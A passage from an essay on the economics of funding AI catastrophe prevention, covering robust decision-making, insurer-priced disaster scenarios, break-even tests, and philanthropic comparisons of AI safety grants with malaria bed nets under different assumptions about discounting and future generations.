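As with Jones's budget, the most important unknown is how much the money would achieve, and nobody has measured it. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* gives some reason for pessimism about laws. Twenty-four American experts judged 11 kinds of legal and policy measures in three rounds in early 2025. They had limited hope that most were feasible or desirable, and became more sceptical over the rounds. Their judgments are evidence about what governments are likely to do, but they don't show that a well-funded research programme would miss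 a target of 1 in 183,000.

### Choosing a policy without choosing a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor recommended policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Two decades earlier, RAND researchers had developed a formal version of this idea called robust decision-making, which water agencies have used to plan for droughts. Analysts test each policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, instead of agreeing on the most likely future and finding the best policy for it. They look for the conditions in which a policy does badly and change it to protect against them.

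In an invented example, a government can do nothing, spend $10 billion on research that removes a hundredth of the risk of the 183-million-death catastrophe, or impose limits on AI that cost $1 trillion and remove a fifth of that risk. The table shows the net gain compared with doing nothing.

| Policy | If the risk is 1 in a million | If it is 0.1% | If it is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | −$10 billion | +$8 billion | +$905 billion |
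| Strict limits | −$1 trillion | −$634 billion | +$17.3 trillion |

Research is the robust choice if the government wants a policy that never does much worse than doing nothing, because it loses at most $10 billion. But analysts often look instead at a policy's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best policy available in each future. The largest regret is $16.4 trillion for research and $1 trillion for the limits, so a government that wanted to minimize its largest regret would choose the limits.

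The method therefore still requires a judgment about how likely each future is. If only the first and last columns were possible, the limits would be better than research on average once the last had more than about a 6% chance. The 5% column is there only because the analyst chose to include it, and adding a column with a 50% risk would favor the limits even more. The analyst therefore still faces Weitzman's problem of deciding how much attention to give the worst model.

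Robust decision-making is more helpful when the government can change course. Suppose it pays for research now and prepares limits that it will impose only if tests show that the risk is 5%. If the tests have a 50% chance of showing this in time, and never give a false alarm, the plan gains more than $9 trillion in the last column and still loses only $10 billion in the first. Researchers can at least investigate whether the tests could work in time.

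Preparing for ordinary accidents may also be useful under a range of assumptions. RAND's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* considers four scenarios in which AI accidents, misuse and disruption do different amounts of damage. It argues that countries that cope well with repeated accidents could end up ahead of those that developed AI first. Backup systems and quick recovery would help in all four scenarios, though not after human extinction.

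### Asking insurers to price a disaster

Break-even analysis also needs a figure for the loss. Carpenter (a professor of government at Harvard), Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose getting it from insurance companies. Their proposal is modelled on a programme the US government set up after the September 11, 2001 attacks, when insurers did not know how to price terrorism risk.

Once a year, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what they would have to pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia and launch a cyberattack on a large cloud provider at about the same time. The Treasury specifies the coordinates of the crash and the length of the cloud outage. Each insurer estimates its losses in six categories, including how much the government would have to cover, and a third party adds up the answers without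 naming the companies. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, total losses came to more than $240 billion.

Carpenter and colleagues want the Treasury to do the same for AI disasters. They think the scenarios would help officials find and fix weaknesses, even if the loss estimates were rough. The terrorism programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year. A similar exercise for AI costing $7 million a year would break even if it lowered the yearly chance of a $240 billion disaster by about 1 in 34,000. That seems easy to achieve if officials act on what they learn.

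Insurers may be reluctant to estimate losses from hypothetical AI events. EconoFact notes that they often doubt they could cover large AI losses, partly because they lack reliable data on past incidents. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly could not buy as much cover as it might need for lawsuits. But an insurer can estimate the loss from a hypothetical event without agreeing to cover it, and Carpenter and colleagues point out that terrorism also looked uninsurable in the autumn of 2001.

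A more serious limitation is that the exercise assumes the attack has already happened. The government learns how much a disaster would cost, but not how likely it is or how much a safety programme would lower the chance. Carpenter and colleagues expect the discipline of underwriting to give less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. I doubt that underwriting alone would do this, because the Treasury picks the scenario and the insurers only price it.

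Insured losses are also smaller than total losses. In a scenario with a radioactive bomb in Atlanta, insurers could assume that injury claims from workers would cover only medical expenses. That leaves out almost everything the value of a statistical life is meant to measure. The method would be useful for a cyberattack on banks, where most of the damage is financial. It can't price extinction, because no insurers or claimants would survive.

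### A yes or no is easier than a rank

A government only has to be confident that a programme's reduction in risk is above the break-even point to approve it, but needs to know how far above to rank it. Suppose experts agree that a $10 billion AI programme would lower the chance of the 183-million-death catastrophe by somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Its benefit-cost ratio is the actual reduction divided by the reduction needed to break even, so it lies between 1.8 and 183. The programme passes at both ends of the range, but if a rival programme has a ratio of 50, nobody can say which should come first.

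Break-even points alone cannot rank programmes, because they leave out how much each programme is likely to reduce the risk. A programme that needs to lower a risk by only 1 in a million would waste money if it could achieve only 1 in a billion, while one that needs to lower it by a full percentage point might easily achieve three.

A funder can set a harder break-even test by comparing the AI programme with its rival. To match the rival's ratio of 50, the AI programme would have to lower the risk by 50 times as much as it needs to break even, or about 1 in 3,700. This is often easier to discuss than the programme's exact benefit, since some people will think 1 in 3,700 is obviously achievable and others will think it is obviously not. But if the experts' estimates run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the required reduction falls well inside that range, and the funder has to judge whether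 the programme can achieve it. The government could avoid that judgement under the simpler test.

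## Philanthropic funders compare AI safety with malaria prevention

A government can apply a break-even test to one programme at a time, but a foundation with a fixed budget must choose whether to spend its next million dollars on mosquito nets or AI safety research. Some organisations rank the two causes on a common scale. The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety refuses to do so, and in 2026 it set aside about a billion dollars for each.

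### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, ranks global problems by three qualities. Scale is how much good solving the whole problem would do. Tractability is how much of the problem extra effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little effort already goes into the problem.

Multiplying a problem's scale, tractability and neglectedness gives an estimate of the good that one more person or dollar would do. Suppose solving a problem would save a million lives, doubling the money spent on it would solve 1% of it, and current spending is $100 million a year. Another $1 million raises spending by 1%, which solves about 0.01% of the problem and saves about 100 lives. If current spending were $1 billion, the same $1 million would save about 10 lives.

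In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, two extra points on any quality mean a tenfold difference, so users can add scores instead of multiplying. This makes large errors easy to miss, because a one-point mistake in the same direction on each quality changes the answer about 32-fold. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, AI risk scored six points higher than health in developing countries in 2016, which made it over a thousand times more promising.

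The current 80,000 Hours list, as Small Wars Journal (2026) reprinted it in January, starts with AI systems that seek power, followed by extreme concentration of power and engineered pandemics. Diseases of poorer countries, including malaria, come eighth of nine, just above climate change. 80,000 Hours is sure that the order is wrong in places. It stopped actively investigating problems unrelated to AI in 2025, so malaria's position depends on older research. It also takes advice from Coefficient Giving, the big AI safety funder, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks.

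The ranking depends heavily on a few beliefs. 80,000 Hours thinks it might rank global health first if it gave no special weight to future generations, animals or transformative AI. If it ignored future generations and animals but still expected human-level AI as soon as 2030, AI and pandemics would plausibly still rank highest because of the danger they pose to people alive now.

Neglectedness is probably the easiest of the three qualities to measure, but it can mislead. A problem may have few people working on it because others have overlooked it, or because they looked and found nothing useful to do.

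### One model or several budgets

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has developed software that covers global health, animal welfare and existential risk in a single model. Users enter a range for each uncertain quantity instead of one guess. Like Jones's simulation, the software repeats its calculation many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. Users can see how their assumptions affect the spread of results.

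A programme's average benefit can be very different from its typical benefit. Suppose the benefit is the product of three independent unknown numbers, each with a 90% chance of being 1 and a 10% chance of being 10. The benefit is 1 in 73% of cases. The average is 6.9, and more than half of that comes from the 2.8% of cases in which at least two of the numbers are 10. Rethink Priorities (2023) similarly found that even in fairly simple short-term projects, much of the expected value came from unlikely combinations of extreme values. A funder who chooses programmes by their average benefit is therefore often paying for a result that will probably not happen.

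Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, divides its money among four sets of assumptions about what matters and how to achieve it, as its *Worldview Diversification* explains. It doesn't compare all its causes on one scale. One set of assumptions favors measurable gains in health and income, which supports funding mosquito nets. Another favors preventing global catastrophes, which supports funding AI safety. The other two emphasize scientific progress and animal welfare.

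Coefficient Giving argues that people with different values may have no neutral way to weigh, say, a child's life today against a safer future. It also has a more practical reason to fund several areas. The best projects in each area run out, so a funder who put everything into one area would end up paying for weak projects there while strong ones elsewhere went unfunded.

One objection to dividing money among causes is that a foundation should do the most good it can. Investors diversify partly to avoid bankruptcy, but Coefficient Giving acknowledges that a foundation faces no comparable risk from a bad bet. In *EA "Worldviews" Need Rethinking*, Chappell (2024) favors dividing money but thinks the foundation's worldviews, as usually described, poorly justify its spending. Someone who counts animals may prefer farm reforms to bed nets, and someone who counts the distant future may prefer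 AI safety, so the case for malaria prevention depends on a worldview that counts only humans in the near term. Coefficient Giving has to decide how much money to allocate to that worldview, and it admits that it has no precise formula.

### A billion dollars for each side

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. The funder expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, after committing $352 million in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

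*AI safety funder bulletin* lists what other donors expect to give in 2026, including $350 million through Longview Philanthropy and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. The list totals about $1.8 billion, compared with roughly $550 million in 2025, but it counts some money twice and leaves out spending by governments and AI companies. If a field's funding rose sixfold, as Coefficient Giving's has since 2024, the field's neglectedness score on 80,000 Hours' scale would fall by about one and a half points.

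Spending on global health rose just as sharply. In July, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced an increase from $175 million. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, looks for the programmes that save or improve the most lives per dollar. In August, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced its largest grant to date, $212 million for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). GiveWell contributed another $64 million.

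Coefficient Giving chose to spend more on health now partly because of AI. It expects that AI, if people manage it safely, could make the world so much richer that fewer people will need this kind of help later. But it gave more weight to the prospect of new donors, and called the increase a one-off.

The equal sums don't show that the last dollar spent on each cause does equal good. Within global health, Coefficient Giving uses a common test. Each dollar must do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, or the grant must add a year of healthy life for every $100 or less. This implies that a healthy year is worth $100,000, wherever the person lives. Applying the same test to an AI grant would require guessing how many years of life it saves.

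### The order changes with the rules

Suppose malaria prevention saves a life for $5,000, and a funder guesses that a $10 billion AI safety programme would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills five billion people by 0.04 percentage points. The AI programme would then save two million lives in expectation, also at $5,000 each. If every life has the same value, the two programmes have the same benefit-cost ratio.

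Suppose the AI programme's analyst counts only Americans, as Shulman and Thornley did, and values each life at $10 million. The catastrophe would kill 183 million Americans, so the programme saves about 73,000 American lives in expectation and has a benefit-cost ratio of 73. If the malaria programme's analyst values each life at $200,000, close to the $190,000 that Lomborg's totals imply, that programme has a ratio of 40.

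The AI programme now looks almost twice as good, although neither programme has changed. Its analyst counts only one death in 27 but values each one 50 times as highly. If the analyst then discounts the AI benefit at 8% a year for ten years, the AI programme's ratio falls to 34 and malaria prevention ranks higher.

GiveWell's estimates can replace the invented malaria figure. *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026) estimates that the $276 million grant will prevent about 67,000 deaths, at a cost of about $4,100 per death prevented.

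| Rules | Malaria at $5,000 per life | Malaria at $4,100 per life | AI programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every life worth $200,000 | 40 | 49 | 40 |
| AI programme counts only Americans, at $10 million each | 40 | 49 | 73 |
| The same, with the AI benefit discounted at 8% for ten years | 40 | 49 | 34 |

With the sourced figure, nets come out ahead when all lives count equally, and the AI programme would have to lower the risk by about 0.049 points to match them. Under the unequal values, nets come out ahead at any discount rate above 4.2%, compared with 6.2% with the invented figure. The AI programme would therefore win by 52 to 49 at Britain's old 3.5% rate, but lose by 37 to 49 at the 7% rate that the United States has brought back.

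The comparison also discounts only one side. The DRC campaigns run from 2027 to 2029, so many of the children they save would have died two or more years from now. Discounting the nets' ratio by 8% a year for two years lowers it from 49 to about 42, still above 34.

Costs vary slightly by year and programme. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) puts the average cost per life saved by grants made between 2022 and 2024 at $5,500 for nets and $4,000 for seasonal malaria medicine. At $200,000 per life, their ratios are about 36 and 50.

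People sometimes confuse the value of a life with the cost of saving one. A reader commenting on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) objected that Jones's case for AI spending values an American life at $10 million, while good charities save a life for about $5,000. The first figure is what people would pay to save a life, and the second is what it costs to save one with bed nets. If every life is worth $10 million, bed nets have a benefit-cost ratio of 2,000, the same as the illustrative AI programme.

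Lower incomes give a foundation no reason to count strangers' deaths for less when it decides whom to help. Governments do have a good reason to value lives differently in different countries. A poor government that valued lives at $10 million would spend money on safety that its citizens might rather spend on food. That reason doesn't apply to a foundation, because it isn't spending the money of the people it helps.

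### Counting only people alive now

Comparing deaths also leaves out how many years of life each victim loses. A child saved by a bed net might live another 60 years, so at $4,100 per death prevented, saving a year of life costs about $70. An AI catastrophe would kill people of all ages, so the average victim would lose fewer years than the child would.

Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, estimated the cost of saving a year of life by preventing extinction, counting only people already alive. The world then had 7.6 billion people, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so he assumed that each would lose 32.5 years. He put the risk of extinction from all causes at 1% over the century, spread evenly across the years, and supposed that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of one year's risk.

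Lewis's model gave an average cost of $9,200 per year of life saved, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. This average probably makes the spending look worse than it is. The model's expected benefit from $1 billion is about 330,000 years of life, or one for every $3,000. The average of the simulated costs is higher because runs in which the money achieves almost nothing have an enormous cost per year.

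Even $3,000 is 30 times Coefficient Giving's limit for health grants. Lewis concluded that preventing extinction is unlikely to be the best buy for someone who cares only about existing people, but is still a good one. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* notes that the British health service and many American agencies will pay over $30,000 for an extra year of healthy life.

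Lewis's assumptions imply that AI safety work costs about $130,000 per expected life saved, but a reader of Lewis's post calculated $125. Both assumed that $1 billion removes a hundredth of the risk. Lewis applied that reduction to one year's risk of 0.01%, whereas the reader applied it to a 10% risk that AI kills everyone within 50 years, which is a thousand times as large. Forecasters dispute the size of the risk, and neither Lewis nor the reader had data on how much of it money removes.

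Defining whom a person-affecting view should count is also hard. Lewis considered a version that includes everyone who will exist regardless of what we do now, such as the victims of a bomb set to explode in a thousand years. Carl Shulman replied that almost anything people do today changes which children are conceived later, so hardly any particular future person will exist regardless. Counting the bomb's victims therefore requires caring about future populations in general, which is a step towards counting future generations.

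### When future people count

Counting future people adds less to the value of preventing one extinction risk when other dangers remain. Thorstad has a simple model of this, which gives every century the same value and the same risk of extinction (Harris 2023, *Summary*). In his reworked biosecurity estimate, biosecurity became 400 times as expensive when the other risks were high.

If the risk is 20% a century and humanity gets through this century, it will last five centuries on average, counting this one. Removing this century's risk therefore gains 20% of five centuries, or one century. If the risk is 2%, the average is 50 centuries, and removing this century's risk gains 2% of 50, which is also one century. So protecting humanity for a century can never be worth more than one century of human life, however large the danger.

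That is still a lot, but it isn't astronomical. An action that lowers this century's risk by a trillionth is worth a trillionth of a century, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good. Permanent reductions are worth more. A reader of Harris's summary calculated that permanently halving a 20% risk would raise the value of the future from four centuries to nine.

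One reply, known as the "time of perils" hypothesis, is that today's danger may be temporary. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one. If humanity survives this century, it can then expect to last another 10,000. Halving this century's risk would therefore add 1,000 expected centuries, compared with half a century if the risk stayed at 20%.

Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall so far. One argument for such a fall is that richer societies will spend more on safety, but new technology may create dangers faster than the spending removes them. Another is that people will settle other planets, which would help against asteroids but probably not against hostile AI.

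One reader of Harris's summary complained that Thorstad had put the most important argument in a footnote. The argument is that a well-controlled superintelligence might protect humanity from every other danger, so surviving the arrival of AI could make the future safe. A second reader called it wishful thinking to expect almost no risk for the rest of time. Wei Dai, another commenter, thought very low risk was likely in the long run, because a civilisation that had invented everything it could would face no surprises from new technology.

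For AI to end the time of perils, people must be able to control a superintelligence, and it must then keep humanity safe for thousands of centuries. But even a 1% chance of this adds about 100 centuries to humanity's expected future, if the later risk is 0.01% per century. Thorstad's argument therefore works only if we can be confident that the time of perils hypothesis is very unlikely, and his objections to particular arguments for it don't quite establish that.

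The next table shows how much a $10 billion programme must lower this century's risk of extinction to be as cost-effective as malaria nets at $70 per year of life. It assumes a constant population of eight billion and no discounting, and uses Lewis's figure of 32.5 years for each person alive now.

| Who counts | Later risk per century | Reduction needed to match nets |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now | Any | 1 in 1,800 |
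| Future people too | 20% | 1 in 28,000 |
| Future people too | 1% | 1 in 560,000 |
| Future people too | 0.01% | 1 in 56 million |

The illustrative cut of 0.04 percentage points, or 1 in 2,500, is slightly too small for the AI programme to beat nets when only existing people count. It is easily large enough in the other three rows, including the one with Thorstad's high continuing risk. His model weakens the claim that preventing extinction outweighs everything else, but under it a large AI programme can still be a better choice than nets if it achieves a cut of this size.

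### Trials for nets, judgement for AI

Researchers have tested mosquito nets in randomised trials, which compare places that received nets with similar places that did not. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* uses a review of such trials to estimate that a year of effective protection lowers a child's risk of dying from malaria by 24% to 56%, depending on the place.

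Before making the DRC grant, GiveWell also checked whether nets had worked there. Provinces receive nets at different times, so it compared nearby households across provincial borders where only one side had recently received nets. Malaria infections and child deaths were lower after the campaigns. GiveWell hired an independent researcher to repeat the analysis.

Besides the trial results, GiveWell needs to know how many children malaria kills in the DRC, where records are poor. It thinks its figure for malaria's share of child deaths could be wrong by 30% in either direction. Nets also wear out, and while more than 80% of infants slept under one just after a campaign, only about 50% did two years later. A grant this large might also lead other donors to give less.

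Allowing for such uncertainties, GiveWell put the programme's cost-effectiveness at 16 times its benchmark as a best guess, with the middle half of its estimates between 5.4 and 20.8 times. If the cost of preventing a death is inversely proportional to cost-effectiveness, that range corresponds to about $3,200 to $12,200 per death prevented, which is wide for one of the best-studied programmes in charity. If a life is valued at $200,000, the benefit-cost ratio at the expensive end is 16, less than half the AI programme's discounted ratio of 34.

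AI safety funders have much less evidence to work with, though they can count researchers, papers and new organisations. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) lists among its successes MATS, a training programme that began as a side project and received its first $250,000 in 2019. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its former participants work in AI safety and security. This is good evidence that the grant helped the field grow, but that growth is only useful if the research makes AI safer.

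The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) measures benefits in quality-adjusted research-years. A funder can use this unit to compare a prize with a workshop, but not to compare either with mosquito nets. If a research-year costs $50,000, $10 billion buys 200,000 of them. For that spending to lower the risk by 0.04 percentage points, each research-year must lower it by an average of 1 in 500 million. Nobody could detect an effect that small, or tell whether the true figure was ten times smaller.

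The cost of saving a life is much more uncertain for AI safety than for nets. The catastrophe would kill five billion people, so if the $10 billion lowers its probability by 1 in 1,000, each life saved costs $2,000. If it lowers the probability by 1 in 100,000, each life saved costs $200,000.

### Adjusting for weak evidence

A funder has good reason to lower an estimate when the evidence for it is weak. For example, a funder might receive 100 proposals to save lives at $5,000 per life, of which ten would do so and 90 would achieve nothing. If the funder relies on good trials, it approves nine of the ten that work and 5% of the others, or between four and five. Two-thirds of the approved proposals work, so the real cost is $7,500 per life. If the funder relies on an expert panel with no data, it also approves nine of the ten, but it approves 60% of the others. Only one approved proposal in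 seven works, so the real cost is $35,000 per life.

Even an unbiased panel can overrate the proposals it funds. Funders pick the proposals that look best, and when the evidence is poor, many of those look good by mistake. How much to correct for this depends on how many of the original proposals were useless, which a funder of AI safety can only guess.

GiveWell responds to uncertainty partly by doing more research before it spends. New evidence from the DRC made it confident enough to give far more than before and to include provinces where nets were closer to its minimum standard. 80,000 Hours is more willing to recommend problems that nobody is sure how to tackle, because it cares about expected value and accepts that many efforts will fail.

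Funders disagree about whether strong evidence deserves extra weight after making this correction. Coefficient Giving reports that its chief executive, Alexander Berger, sees some additional value in GiveWell's safer and better-tested grants because they spread the foundation's risk. Otis Reid, who runs its global health work, thinks the cost-effectiveness comparison already includes these advantages.

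Reid's position is sound if the estimates are unbiased averages. If the 0.04 points already allow for the chance that the research fails, lowering the figure again for weak evidence counts the same doubt twice. Requiring trials would also exclude any danger that can happen only once. Funders often have to make early grants without good evidence, as they did with the first grant to MATS.

But the estimates may be biased, because the people who make them often work in AI safety or have chosen to fund it. Good evidence also helps funders correct mistakes, a benefit that a single estimate doesn't capture. If bed nets stop working, surveys will show more sick children and GiveWell can move its money. An AI safety funder could spend billions on the wrong research without finding out. This is a reason to prefer AI projects with checkable results, such as tests that catch dangerous behavior in existing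 models, even if their effect on extinction risk remains a guess.

The size of the correction matters most when the comparison is close. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every later century, the illustrative AI programme buys a year of life for about $6, compared with $70 for nets. Dividing the programme's estimated effect by ten almost removes its lead. If the later risk is 0.01% per century, the programme is more than 20,000 times as cost-effective as nets, and a tenfold correction doesn't change the ranking. A funder who accepts that long, safe future would choose AI safety on almost any evidence, unless they trust claims less as the promised benefits grow.
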